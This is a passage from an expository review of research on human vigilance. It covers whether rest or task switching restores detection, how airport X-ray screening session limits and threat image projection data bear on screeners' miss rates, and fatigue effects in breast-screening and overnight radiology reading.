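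The differences between the other tasks are less certain than their ordering suggests. Sensitivity changed significantly only after rest, when it rose, and after continuing the original task, when it fell. The 95% confidence interval for the change after the verbal memory task, −0.001 to 0.049, overlaps with the one for rest, 0.034 to 0.072. A rough calculation from these intervals gives p = .07 for the difference, so the verbal memory task, the best of the second tasks, might have been as good as resting. The letter task produced half of rest's benefit for sensitivity in this experiment and none in the first.

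### Does the second task need to use different parts of the mind?

Helton and Russell explain the ordering by shared mental resources. Christopher Wickens proposed in the 1970s that people have several separate pools of mental capacity instead of a single one. Watching the ovals uses two of these: the capacity to sustain attention, and spatial working memory, which is needed to remember the usual position for comparison. The less a second task uses these two, the more recovery it should allow. The letter task uses sustained attention, the spatial memory task uses spatial memory, and the verbal memory task uses neither, while continuing to watch the ovals uses both. Helton and Russell reject the broader popular idea that the decrement occurs because any effort uses up willpower.

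Earlier experiments offer some support. Caggiano and Parasuraman (2004) had people do a spatial vigilance task and a memory task at the same time, and found a decrement when the memory task was spatial but not when it was verbal. In Helton and Russell's earlier studies, either kind of memory task made the decrement worse, but a spatial one worsened it more when the vigilance task was also spatial. So doing any other task may worsen the decrement, and doing a similar one may worsen it further.

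The main statistical argument in *Rest is best* is about the order of the five conditions. The theory predicted that rest would come first, verbal memory second, the letters and spatial memory next in either order, and carrying on last. Two of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction. The results matched one of them for sensitivity and the other for response time. Helton and Russell calculate that the chance of a match is 2/120, or .017.

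That figure overstates the support for the theory. Nearly every account of the decrement predicts that people who continue the same task will do worst. Assuming this leaves 24 possible orders for the other four conditions, and the chance of a match is 1 in 12. If rest is also expected to come first, only the three middle tasks remain to be ordered. Two of their six possible orders fit, so the chance rises to 1 in 3. The match for response time adds little evidence, because it comes from the same people in the same session. Helton and Russell would object to assuming that rest comes first, since a blank pause with a countdown hardly seems more stimulating than a memory game. That is a fair point against the understimulation account, but it supports depletion in general more than it supports separate pools.

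Helton and Russell acknowledge that the tasks may also have differed in how demanding they were, not only in the type of mental work they required. If the verbal task helped because it was verbal, employers should rotate people at a screen to talking or writing, but if it helped because it was easier, they should rotate them to light duties of any kind.

### A harder task that still helped

Ralph, Onderwater, Thomson and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, tested this more stringently with a second task that was demanding and, like the first, visuospatial. About 160 people did a visuospatial vigilance task. In the middle, some rested, some switched to the second task, and some continued the vigil. In a follow-up, people rated the second task as harder than the vigil on all six scales of a standard workload questionnaire, including effort and frustration. They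 found the vigil more boring, felt less motivated during it and said their minds wandered more.

Both rest and switching to a similar, demanding task reduced the slowing of responses. If the second task had depleted the same reserve as the first, the people who switched should have gained little. Ralph and colleagues conclude that breaking the monotony helps, even when the new task is hard.

Their conclusion opposes Helton and Russell's, but the response times from the two studies are compatible. In *Rest is best*, the students who switched to spatial memory slowed by 18 milliseconds, while those who continued the original task slowed by 41. A spatial task therefore reduced the slowing in both laboratories, but whether it does so as well as rest is still disputed.

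In the experiment by Ralph and colleagues, neither resting nor switching tasks made people better at finding targets than continuing the original task. Accuracy was the same in all three groups. Rest did make responses faster, but the people who sped up most after resting tended to lose hits (r = .27, p = .05), which suggests that some of them had traded accuracy for speed. There was no sign of this in the group that switched tasks.

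The clearest evidence on how switching and resting might differ comes from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, 17 people switched to the Stroop task, a classic test of resisting distraction, for three minutes. Their accuracy then held up significantly better than that of people who carried on (p = .042). People who rested did not do significantly better than those who carried on, but the estimated benefits of resting and switching were nearly equal, so the difference in significance is no reason to prefer switching.

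In the drift-diffusion model, however, the two groups appeared to keep up their accuracy in different ways. The drift rate for the digit 3, which had held up after the rest, fell by 0.43 after the Stroop task, not much less than in the group that carried on. The people who had switched made up for this by becoming more cautious, requiring more evidence before they decided either way. The difference in caution between them and those who carried on was only marginal, but if this pattern holds in a larger sample, rest preserves the ability, while a change of task encourages people to compensate for losing it. Compensating in this way normally slows people down, which is a problem where a conveyor belt sets the pace.

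Other comparisons have found that what people do during a break matters less than theory suggests. *Combating the vigilance decrement*, a Purdue University thesis, compared six ways of spending the time between two vigilance tasks, including rest, nature, demanding mental tasks and more vigilance. Few of the expected differences appeared. Schumann and colleagues describe a field experiment in which the type of break mattered less than whether there was one.

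### Choosing the second task for a rotation

The competing accounts all imply that the second task should not be another search for rare targets. On the depletion account, another search would keep using the capacity to sustain attention. On the understimulation account, it would be just as dull as the first. And if people reduce their effort because almost everything they see is harmless, a second stream of harmless items would give them no reason to try harder.

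This is evidence against moving someone from one X-ray screen to another, or from X-ray images to security cameras. The nearest laboratory equivalent is switching to the letter task. The letters looked quite different from the ovals and required a different judgement, but the benefit to sensitivity ranged from nothing to half that of a rest. Two screens showing the same kind of image have even more in common than those two tasks. The move might still make people respond faster and feel less bored, without improving detection.

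Answering travellers' questions or directing a queue would be a good second task for baggage screeners, because the work is varied, involves talking rather than searching, and lets them see that they are achieving something. It is less clear how much searching bags by hand would help. It gets screeners on their feet and away from the screen, which should help if monotony is the problem. But it also requires visual search and spatial memory, which should limit recovery if those are what screen work has tired. Existing experiments don't establish which effect matters more.

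The experiments are also very short. In *Rest is best*, the longest session lasted about seven minutes, and participants knew it would soon be over. In the first experiment, 18 percent of the ovals were targets, far more than the share of bags that contain a bomb. None of these experiments follows people who alternate between the same two jobs through a working day, when the second job may become as monotonous as the first.

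Repetition matters because performance can keep falling from one spell to the next even if each change of task brings a partial recovery. Suppose a screener starts with a hit rate of 0.90, each spell at the screen lowers it by 0.12, and each change of task restores half of everything lost so far. The second spell starts at 0.84, the third at 0.81, and later ones settle towards 0.78, with the hit rate falling to about 0.66 by the end of each. An experiment with a single interruption would show only the rise from 0.78 to 0.84. Real losses probably level off sooner than this, since the decline slows as a watch goes on. But in the experiment by Ross and colleagues the second rest did not help, which is a reason not to assume that every interruption works like the first.

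Workplace research on rotation often has aims other than better detection. *New work situations call for familiar work design methods*, for example, deals with workplaces where digital systems tell employees how to carry out each step, which may leave the work too undemanding to be satisfying. Rotation could make such work more satisfying without improving detection. To test its effect on detection, an employer would have to randomly assign screeners to rotation, rest or continuous work for whole shifts, and count how many known targets each group caught in each spell at the screen.

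## Do baggage screeners miss more after 20 or 30 minutes?

At ordinary workloads, airport screeners miss slightly more threats the longer they sit at the X-ray screen. The increase becomes worrying mainly when bags arrive quickly. Regulators set their session limits before most of the research on screeners existed, and nobody seems sure how they chose them.

### The limits and their origin

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray in the European Union "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then spend at least 10 minutes away from images. The limit applies only when there is an uninterrupted flow of images, and the word "normally" allows some exceptions. Screeners of hold baggage have the same limit.

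Screeners can comply with the regulation without resting, by spending the 10 minutes directing passengers or searching bags by hand, so in practice the rule often means rotating tasks. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) describes teams whose members move between the screen, manual searches and helping passengers unload their belongings.

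*Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, by Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reports that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers work at the X-ray for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. These sessions are longer than European ones, but an officer on this pattern spends only about a third of the time looking at images, while the European rule permits up to two thirds.

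The European limit probably still stands. The European Commission amended the regulation in February 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* and called the changes minor. Europalov's *Sikkerhet i sivil luftfart* (2026), a Norwegian summary, says the amendment covers areas including access control, vehicle examination and aircraft security, none of which concerns the length of a screening session. It is harder to confirm that the American figure is still current. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2019), in slides also titled *Determining the Optimal Time on X-Ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, still called 30 minutes the standard in November 2019.

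Neither the 20-minute nor the 30-minute limit appears to come from research on baggage screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, could trace the 20-minute limit only to an airport security expert, who believed it came from vigilance research. Speed and colleagues found the origin of the 30-minute limit unclear, and report that people asked about it often cite vigilance research too. Experiments like Mackworth's clock test do show performance declining within 15 to 30 minutes, so both limits look reasonable if screening bags is similar to that task.

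### How a bag differs from a clock

Speed and colleagues doubt that it is. The table is based on their comparison of the two kinds of task.

| | Clock test or radar watch | X-ray inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | The apparatus sets it | The screener largely sets it, by stopping or reversing the belt |
| Time a target stays visible | 2 to 1,500 milliseconds in the experiments that See and colleagues pooled | Several seconds, or as long as the screener keeps the image |
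| Result of a brief lapse | A miss that nobody can correct | Usually nothing, because the screener can look again |
| Targets | Usually one simple event at a time | Many kinds of object, sometimes several in one bag |

Screeners miss a bomb in a bag because they never look at the right part of the image, or because they look at it and decide it is harmless. A blink is not enough to make them miss it, as it can be for someone watching a clock for a brief signal, because the bomb is still there a second later. If long sessions do harm, one would expect screeners to cut their searches short, becoming faster but less accurate. In most of the experiments on rest and task switching, however, reactions slowed.

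Screeners also get small interruptions that a laboratory watch lacks, as when they ask colleagues for advice, send bags for a manual search, or wait for passengers to clear the end of the belt. In a 1985 review cited by Speed and colleagues, Craig noted that inspectors in the field often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a stretch, even when the whole inspection takes much longer. If interruptions of 30 seconds help, as Jenkins's experiment suggests, many screeners may already be getting enough of them.

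Screeners' control over the pace has limits, though. Latscha and colleagues cite field research in which screeners sped up when queues were long. Some airports also limit the time allowed for each image. A busy checkpoint may therefore resemble a clock test more closely than a quiet checkpoint does.

### Simulated screening

*Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, a 2007 conference paper by Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, reports the longest published test of working screeners. A national security agency had 66 certified airline screeners look for guns, knives, explosive devices and opaque objects in simulated images of carry-on bags. They worked without scheduled breaks for 4 hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first.

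Hits and false alarms both fell over the four hours. The hit rate was significantly lower in the third and fourth hours than in the first, but the drop from the first hour to the second was not significant. False alarms had already fallen significantly by the second hour. Sensitivity, measured as A′, did not change significantly, so Ghylin and colleagues concluded that the screeners had adopted a stricter criterion.

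Ghylin and colleagues also split response times into the time spent searching an image and the time spent on everything else, such as judging a suspicious object. For correctly reported threats, search time fell after the first hour but the remaining time did not. Growing familiarity with the images should have shortened both, so they infer that the screeners were cutting their searches short. One would expect this kind of decline from the comparison with a clock test.

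The experiment is a poor test of a 20- or 30-minute limit because the agency supplied the results only in hourly blocks. An early drop in performance would be averaged over the whole first hour and would make the later hours look better by comparison. For security reasons, the published hit and false alarm rates are also multiplied by an undisclosed constant, so other researchers can't recalculate sensitivity with a different measure.

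That matters because the usual measures may not suit X-ray images. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for targets and for harmless items. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis, reviews several studies that doubt both d′ and A′ for this task. Evidence seems to vary more among bags with a threat, perhaps because some threats are obvious and others almost invisible. An alternative measure allows for this:

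dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a threat. Studies of X-ray inspection have found that s is about 0.6. When s = 1, the formula reduces to d′.

The choice of sensitivity measure can change the conclusion. In the earlier example of a stricter criterion, where hits fell from 0.80 to 0.65 and false alarms from 0.05 to 0.02, d′ barely changed. With s = 0.6, dₐ falls by 12 percent, from 2.22 to 1.96. So when hits and false alarms fall together in a screening task, the screeners may have lost some ability as well as become more reluctant to report threats. A′ has a different formula but has been questioned on similar grounds, so the finding that Ghylin's screeners kept their sensitivity is less secure than it looks.

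Two later simulations tested breaks directly. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019), as Buser and colleagues describe it, novices screened images for an hour with 10-minute breaks every 20 minutes, 5-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked. The three groups performed equally well, and Chavaillaz and colleagues concluded that airports could let screeners decide when to pause. But the experiment can't show that screeners do as well without rest, because nobody worked the whole hour without a break.

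In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave professional screeners a 60-minute simulated task. One group had a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other had none. Detection performance did not decline in either group, and the breaks made no difference to it. The recovery fraction can't be calculated for this study because there was no loss to recover.

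When 12.5 percent of the bags contained a target, false alarms fell from the first 20 minutes to the second, and screeners spent less and less time on each image throughout the hour. According to Buser and colleagues, who summarise the earlier experiment, this again suggested a change in readiness to report targets rather than a loss of ability to detect them. The screeners who worked without breaks also reported more distress. In this experiment, the European schedule made the work more comfortable but did not measurably improve detection.

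Another comparison is with aircraft inspectors, who look for cracks and other faults in metal parts. They can sometimes perform steadily for much longer than half an hour, but this can't be assumed. Ghylin and colleagues describe a test by Drury, Green and Lin (2006) in which trained inspectors using fluorescent dye detected fewer faults as the task went on. A 3-minute break after every 20 minutes improved performance, mainly by reducing false alarms and increasing speed, but only in the daytime and only when the task lasted two hours. When the researchers repeated the test in a laboratory with experienced industrial workers, detection stayed steady. In a different test, inspectors who checked for cracks with an electrical probe did equally well in 30-minute and 90-minute periods over six days.

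### Sandia's two-hour test

The results of the best simulated test of the American limit are not public. Speed and colleagues planned to have about 240 TSA officers from six airports examine images for two hours without a break, on a copy of the X-ray equipment they used at work. About one bag in ten contained an explosive device or part of one. Each image of a bag with a threat had a matching image of the same bag without it, which allows a good estimate of false alarms on bags that look suspicious. Cameras tracked the officers' eyes, so an analyst could see whether they stopped searching each image sooner as the session went on.

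Kudrick and Speed (2015), in *Enhancing Human Performance at the Airport Security Checkpoint*, put the number of officers tested at 187, which was fewer than planned. These officers judged 87,438 bags, an average of about 467 each. Sandia National Laboratories' *Data collection for the Transportation Security Administration* describes the collection as unparalleled in many ways, with more than 80 million eye-tracking records. Sandia could not share the results at that time, according to the November 2019 slides, which refer questions about the work to the TSA.

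The data would probably reveal a decline of 4 or 5 percentage points in the hit rate between the start and the half-hour mark. If the bags were spread evenly over the two hours, each 10-minute period contained about 720 threats across all the officers. At a hit rate of 85 percent, chance alone would give the average for one period a standard error of about 1.3 points. The main weakness is the slow pace, an average of 3.9 bags a minute, because most of the problems in records from real checkpoints occur at faster paces.

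There are other unpublished studies, because research on screeners in the United States is often sensitive. Speed and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Sensitivity or readiness to report fell over time in some studies, one of them rose in others, and neither changed in others still.

### Threat image projection

Real bombs are so rare at checkpoints that researchers can't measure detection there by waiting for one. Threat image projection (TIP) solves this by inserting stored images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. These insertions usually appear in 1 to 4 percent of images, according to Buser's thesis. After the screener reports or passes the bag, the system reveals that it contained a test image. Airports introduced TIP partly to offset the misses that occur because real threats are rare.

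For the study of long sessions, TIP has the great advantage of measuring people at their real job. It also has three drawbacks.

Threat image projection (TIP) measures only hits. Airports record how many bags screeners send for a manual search (the reject rate), but not which of those bags were harmless, so a water bottle that breaks the rules on liquids counts the same as a false alarm. TIP records therefore cannot show whether a falling hit rate reflects worse discrimination or a stricter criterion.

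The inserted images may be easier or harder to notice than real threats. Buser reports that Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) judged a third of TIP images to look unrealistic, so a screener could sometimes catch one by noticing that it was inserted rather than by recognizing the threat. But Buser's own analysis of a large European airport found that TIP results can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect threats in operation.

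Individual screeners' results are also noisy. Buser recommends about 100 TIP images per screener for acceptable reliability, but even then, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points if the true hit rate is 86 percent. A screener may see only two or three TIP images in a 20-minute session, so measuring how performance changes over time requires combining data from thousands of sessions.

### Records from working checkpoints

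Meuter and Lacherez (2016) made the first of these curves from one airport's TIP records of sessions lasting up to 30 minutes. The results given here are as reported by Buser and colleagues. Time on task had no overall effect, and the hit rate stayed stable when the task load (the number of images to judge per minute) was low. Above the median load of 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30.

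That means missed threats rose from 6 in 100 to 8 and then to 13. This is the strongest evidence for a limit of 20 minutes rather than 30, and because of the median split, it applied to half the images at that airport. More than two thirds of the decline in detection came in the last third of the session, whereas in a clock test the decline comes early.

The late drop may not be entirely due to fatigue, because the screeners were not randomly assigned to work for 20 or 30 minutes. A supervisor who is short of staff may keep people at the screen longer at times of day when queues are long and bags are hardest to read. Part of the difference between minute 20 and minute 30 would then be due to these harder conditions.

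Latscha and colleagues analysed a much larger dataset of 642,035 TIP images seen by 1,482 screeners over two years at one European airport. They mainly compared detection in a quiet room away from the checkpoint with detection beside the conveyor belt, and the same screeners worked in both places. The hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room. Screeners at the belt missed about 13 percent of the inserted threats, so the move prevented roughly one miss in twelve. Screeners in the room also took about 0.6 seconds longer over the images in which they missed a threat.

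The hit rate fell as sessions went on, and it fell faster at high task loads, as Meuter and Lacherez had found. The decline was tiny, though with so many images even a tiny effect is statistically significant. It did not differ between the two places, which suggests that noise and impatient passengers do not cause it. As sessions went on, screeners spent less time on bags whose threats they missed but about as long on bags whose threats they caught, so the pattern again looks more like shortened searching than slower thinking.

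These results apply only to sessions of 5 to 25 minutes, because Latscha and colleagues left out longer ones. They show that little goes wrong within the European limit, but not what would happen beyond it. The measure of task load was also crude, since the records gave only a daily average for each screener. Averaging busy and quiet spells would make the effect of a busy spell look smaller than it was.

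### A trial of sessions of up to an hour

Buser and colleagues had permission from the national aviation authorities to exceed the limit, provided they monitored detection and stopped immediately if security was at risk. They randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to two groups and kept those who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 screeners in the study group could screen for up to 60 minutes, while the 19 in the control group continued to rotate after about 20. All of them worked in a remote screening room near the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to judge each image. Over 18 weeks, they examined 436,512 images.

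In the study group, the hit rate fell significantly with time on task at high task loads, but not at low or average ones. At all loads, screeners also became slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search as time went on.

The text of the paper misprints its most important number, the interaction between time on task and task load, as b = 0.140. A positive value would mean that a high load protects screeners against the effect of time, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The results table gives the same effect as an odds ratio of 0.869 (confidence interval 0.802 to 0.942), whose logarithm is −0.140, so the text is missing a minus sign. The graph and discussion also fit the negative value, which means that time on task harms performance more when the load is high.

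The following table shows the hit rates that the published model, with the corrected sign, predicts for a typical screener in the trial and in the records that Latscha and colleagues analysed. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and "low" and "high" loads are one standard deviation below and above the average load. The trial figures are for midday, and those from Latscha and colleagues are for screening beside the belt in January and February.

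| Task load | Trial, early | Trial, late | Latscha and colleagues, early | Latscha and colleagues, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Average | 86.9% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| High | 86.9% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% |

Neither paper gives the standard deviation in minutes, but it must be larger in the trial, where sessions were longer. The larger drop in the trial therefore does not mean that those screeners tired more quickly. Within normal European sessions, even a high load raises the miss rate by less than a percentage point. In the trial, a high load raised misses from 13 in 100 to almost 19. The small rise at low load and the small fall at average load could both be due to chance.

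The study group judged about seven images a minute, calculated from the average number of images and the average session length. Detection held up at that average rate, although it was well above the 5.4 images a minute at which Meuter and Lacherez began to see a decline. The remote room may have helped, or the bags or equipment may have made each image easier to judge. A high load in one airport may be normal in another, so an airport can't simply use a threshold of images per minute from a study done elsewhere.

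The averages also suggest that the work was intermittent. Screeners spent 3.6 seconds on each image and saw seven images a minute, so they were examining bags for about 25 seconds of every minute. The European limit applies only to an uninterrupted flow of images, but the paragraph that sets it gives no minimum length for an interruption.

### Could airports relax the limits?

Buser and colleagues think airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. They want other airports to replicate the result in remote rooms first, then run trials at the checkpoint. The proposal is cautious, but several features of their trial make the evidence for even 40 minutes weaker than the average hit rates suggest.

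The screeners could stop when they felt tired or lost concentration. They ended 129 of the study group's 1,170 sessions (11 percent) for reasons of their own. These may be the sessions in which detection would have fallen if the screeners had been made to continue. The records from late in the hour therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt able to work. Requiring every screener to work for 40 minutes would not reproduce the conditions of the trial.

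Most sessions ended well before the hour. The average length was 34.7 minutes, so there is much less evidence about the 55th minute than about the 25th. The 15 screeners who answered a survey said, on average, that screening became difficult at 39 minutes and that the best session length was 32 minutes.

About 2 percent of the images in the trial were TIP images, or about five in an average session of the study group, and screeners learned immediately whether they had caught each one. This feedback is an automatic version of the supervision that raised detection in Bergum and Lehr's experiment. TIP also gives screeners a reason to expect threats. Longer sessions might do more harm where no threats are inserted, so any argument for longer sessions based on this trial should assume that TIP is in use.

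The comparison between the groups was imprecise. The average hit rate was 85.5 percent in the study group and 85.7 percent in the control group, but hit rates varied widely between screeners, and the groups had just 22 and 19 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 4.6 points worse to 4.2 points better for the study group. If longer sessions lowered the hit rate by 4.6 points, misses would rise by almost a third. The finding that detection held up at average loads comes from the analysis of sessions within the study group, which is more precise but lacks the protection of random assignment, because nobody assigned busy periods or session lengths.

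In the trial, the study group reported no more distress or worry than the control group, and reported more engagement. In the laboratory, breaks had reduced distress, but the screeners who worked without breaks there had no choice about it. The results may differ because screeners in the trial were free to stop, and perhaps also because they found it a relief to sit in a quiet room away from passengers.

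Buser and colleagues also point out that only 15 percent of images came at loads high enough to cause a decline, so the effect on the airport's overall hit rate was minor. By the table's figures, a loss of 5.5 points on 15 percent of images lowers the average by less than a point. The average is a fair measure for accidental violations, such as a forgotten pocketknife. For deliberate attacks, the hit rate late in a busy session matters more than the weekly average, because an attacker can choose to arrive when the queue is longest.

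A limit that varies with task load would fit the evidence better than a single number of minutes. An airport could keep sessions to 20 minutes when bags arrive quickly and allow 30 or 40 at other times, with screeners free to stop earlier. The European rule already does this in part, since it exempts sessions in which the flow of bags is interrupted. But during busy periods, airports have the fewest people to spare for rotation and supervisors will be most tempted to ignore the limit. No one has yet tested such a scheme against a fixed limit.

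Adrian Schwaninger co-wrote the novice experiment, the 60-minute simulation, the field trial and the comparison of remote and local screening. These studies are careful, and the largest did find a decline. But the records least favorable to longer sessions come from Meuter and Lacherez, who are not in his group. Their figure of 87 percent after half an hour at a busy checkpoint needs to be tested at a similar checkpoint, because a trial in a quiet room can't show whether it holds there.

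Airports have better ways to catch more threats than changing the session limit by ten minutes. In these records, the differences between screeners are far larger than any effect of time. Based on the variation that Latscha and colleagues report, a screener one standard deviation below average would catch about 80 percent of inserted threats, and a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 92 percent. At average load, detection changed by only about half a percentage point from early to late in a normal session. Latscha and colleagues conclude that better selection and training are more promising than moving screeners to a remote room. Judging by the same figures, they are also more promising than stricter breaks within the present limits.

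## Do limits on the length of a shift protect detection?

Shift limits probably prevent some errors by keeping people off the task when they are short of sleep, but there is little evidence that they restore detection. They also address a different problem from the session limits at airports. Detection could depend on time since the last break, time since the shift began, or time awake. The time of day matters too, because the early hours of the morning are hard even for someone who slept well the day before.

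Suppose a radiologist wakes at 8 a.m., starts a night shift at 8 p.m. and returns from a break at 5 a.m. Their time on task is back to zero, but they have been on duty for nine hours and awake for 21. The table shows what some typical rules limit.

| Rule | Time since a break | Hours into the shift | Hours awake and time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions of at most 20 minutes | at most 20 minutes | no limit | no limit |
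| Shifts of at most 8 hours | up to 8 hours | at most 8 | no limit; the shift can still end at 6 a.m. |
| At least 11 hours off between shifts | no limit | no limit | more chance to sleep, but work at any hour |

On most shifts, hours on duty and hours awake increase together, so when a study finds more errors late at night, it is hard to tell which of them matters. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* found more disagreements over ankle X-rays that doctors first read outside normal hours. It acknowledges this problem, and its data do not show how long each doctor had been working.

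### A million mammograms

The largest body of evidence on time since a break comes from breast screening in England. Two qualified readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They read the mammograms in batches of about 35 women, and fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned batches at 46 screening centres to one of two reading orders. In the control group, both readers went through a batch in the same order, so if attention faded, it would fade for both readers on the same women, those at the end of the batch. In the other group, one reader worked forwards and the other backwards, so the women one reader saw last were the first the other saw.

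Reversing the order made no detectable difference in the trial, which included 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Readers detected 5,272 cancers (0.88 percent of women) when they used opposite orders and 5,212 (0.87 percent) when they used the same order. Recall rates were 4.14 and 4.17 percent, respectively. The trial was large enough to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the confidence interval excludes a benefit of that size.

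The odds that the first reader would detect a cancer were nearly the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), even though a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes to read, which is long enough for most of the decline on a clock test. Readers did recall fewer women as a batch went on, from 6.4 percent at the start to 4.6 percent at the 40th woman.

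Many readers go through several batches without stopping. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) reconstructed these longer sessions from the times of readers' decisions, counting any gap of at least 20 minutes as a break. They used data on 1,069,566 women from the same trial. Over 200 women in a row, which takes most readers more than two hours, the recall rate fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, after adjusting for the women's age and previous screening. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Cancer detection did not change significantly, so they conclude that screening programmes should let readers assess up to 200 women without a break if they wish.

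The evidence that detection held up is weaker than it sounds. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to 0.998⁴⁰, or 0.92, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.03. The best estimate is that readers detected about 8 percent fewer cancers by the end of a long session, though the interval runs from a loss of about a fifth to a slight gain.

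A stricter criterion would produce a loss of about this size without any change in ability. Readers recalled 4.7 percent of women without cancer in the first 30 cases of a working day and 3.5 percent between the 91st and 200th cases. If a reader starts with a hit rate of 80 percent and their d′ stays the same, this drop in false alarms corresponds to a fall in the hit rate to 76 percent, a relative loss of 5 percent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also attribute the fall in recalls to a stricter criterion, but they think it caused English readers to miss few cancers because these readers recall women with even minimal signs.

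They contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which did find a significant loss. Norwegian radiologists' detection of cancers fell by 5 percent over their first 100 cases. The English odds ratio implies a loss of 4 percent over the same number, so the results may not differ. The change in Norway amounted to one fewer cancer detected and 50 fewer false alarms per 5,000 women. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against the anxiety and cost of unnecessary tests.

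Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers who had been away for at least eight hours recalled 5 percent of women at first and 3.5 percent by the 200th woman. After any break of 20 minutes or more, the rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent over the same number of women. This fits Broadbent's suspicion that rest pauses in general make people more ready to report a target. With more frequent breaks, breast screening readers would probably raise more false alarms and perhaps find a few more cancers.

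Like the screeners in the airport trial, the English readers chose when to stop, so their longest sessions may come from days when they felt fresh. A manager can't tell from the results what would happen if readers had to examine 200 women in a row.

The 2016 trial also provides rough evidence on whether detection falls over the working day. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report separate results for batches that were the first of the day for both readers and batches that both readers examined later. When the trial's two groups are combined, readers detected cancer in 0.85 percent of women in both kinds of batch. But the typical reader examined only two batches a day, about an hour's work, and the trial didn't record working hours, other duties or breaks, so it provides little evidence about the eighth hour of a shift.

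### Late hours and night shifts

Overnight hospital radiology provides better evidence on long shifts, because a second radiologist often checks the first one's report. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 scans of the abdomen or pelvis, read at one institution by 32 radiology fellows, who are qualified doctors in advanced training. Senior radiologists reviewed the fellows' reports and counted any discrepancy that affected the patient's care as an error.

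| When the fellows read the scans | Scans | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,195 | 44 | 2.0% |
| Night, first half | 4,537 | 115 | 2.5% |
| Night, second half | 3,358 | 125 | 3.7% |

The fellows' error rate was half a percentage point higher in the first half of the night than during the day, a difference that chance could easily explain. At the daytime rate, they would have made about 82 fewer errors at night, and about 70 percent of those extra errors came in the second half. Those hours, from roughly 1 to 7 a.m., are both late in the shift and a time when people are usually less alert, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hours worked from that of the time of day.

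The fellows already had generous time off. *The Off Hours Effect in Radiology* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2020) reports that they had at least 11 hours off before each of these assignments and worked no more than five in a row. Maitray Patel, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business that errors were more common at night even though the work was less intense. Time off before a shift evidently did not make the end of the night as safe as the day.

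Other American studies found more errors late in shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* describes one by Ruutiainen and colleagues, who checked 8,062 images that ten trainees had read during shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies appeared in 2 percent of reports from the last two hours and 1 percent of earlier ones. The same review summarises *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, on busier shifts and late in shifts. Busy shifts often run late, so if workload is the main cause, a limit on hours might achieve less than these associations suggest.

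The difficulty of the images matters as well. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* analysed 5,883,980 examinations that radiologists at an American company had read remotely. For common examinations, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports a larger difference for MRI and for CT scans of blood vessels, from 0.15 percent by day to 0.23 percent overnight. These rates are far below the fellows' 2 to 4 percent, probably in part because the studies found and classified errors differently, so comparisons within each study are more useful than comparisons between studies.

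Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, found the opposite pattern in 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital. Senior colleagues made clinically important corrections to 28.9 percent of reports from the first part of the day shift and 22.2 percent from the rest. At night, the rate fell from 22.9 percent before 2 a.m. to 19.0 percent afterwards.

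Workload may explain much of this. The juniors read 30 reports an hour in the first half of the night but only ten an hour in the second. They also had at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Another possible reason is that the senior radiologists who checked the reports also worked night shifts. Tired checkers find fewer errors, so a low correction rate at 4 a.m. could mean that both doctors missed something. The American fellows' error counts are more trustworthy because senior colleagues reviewed the night's scans the following day.

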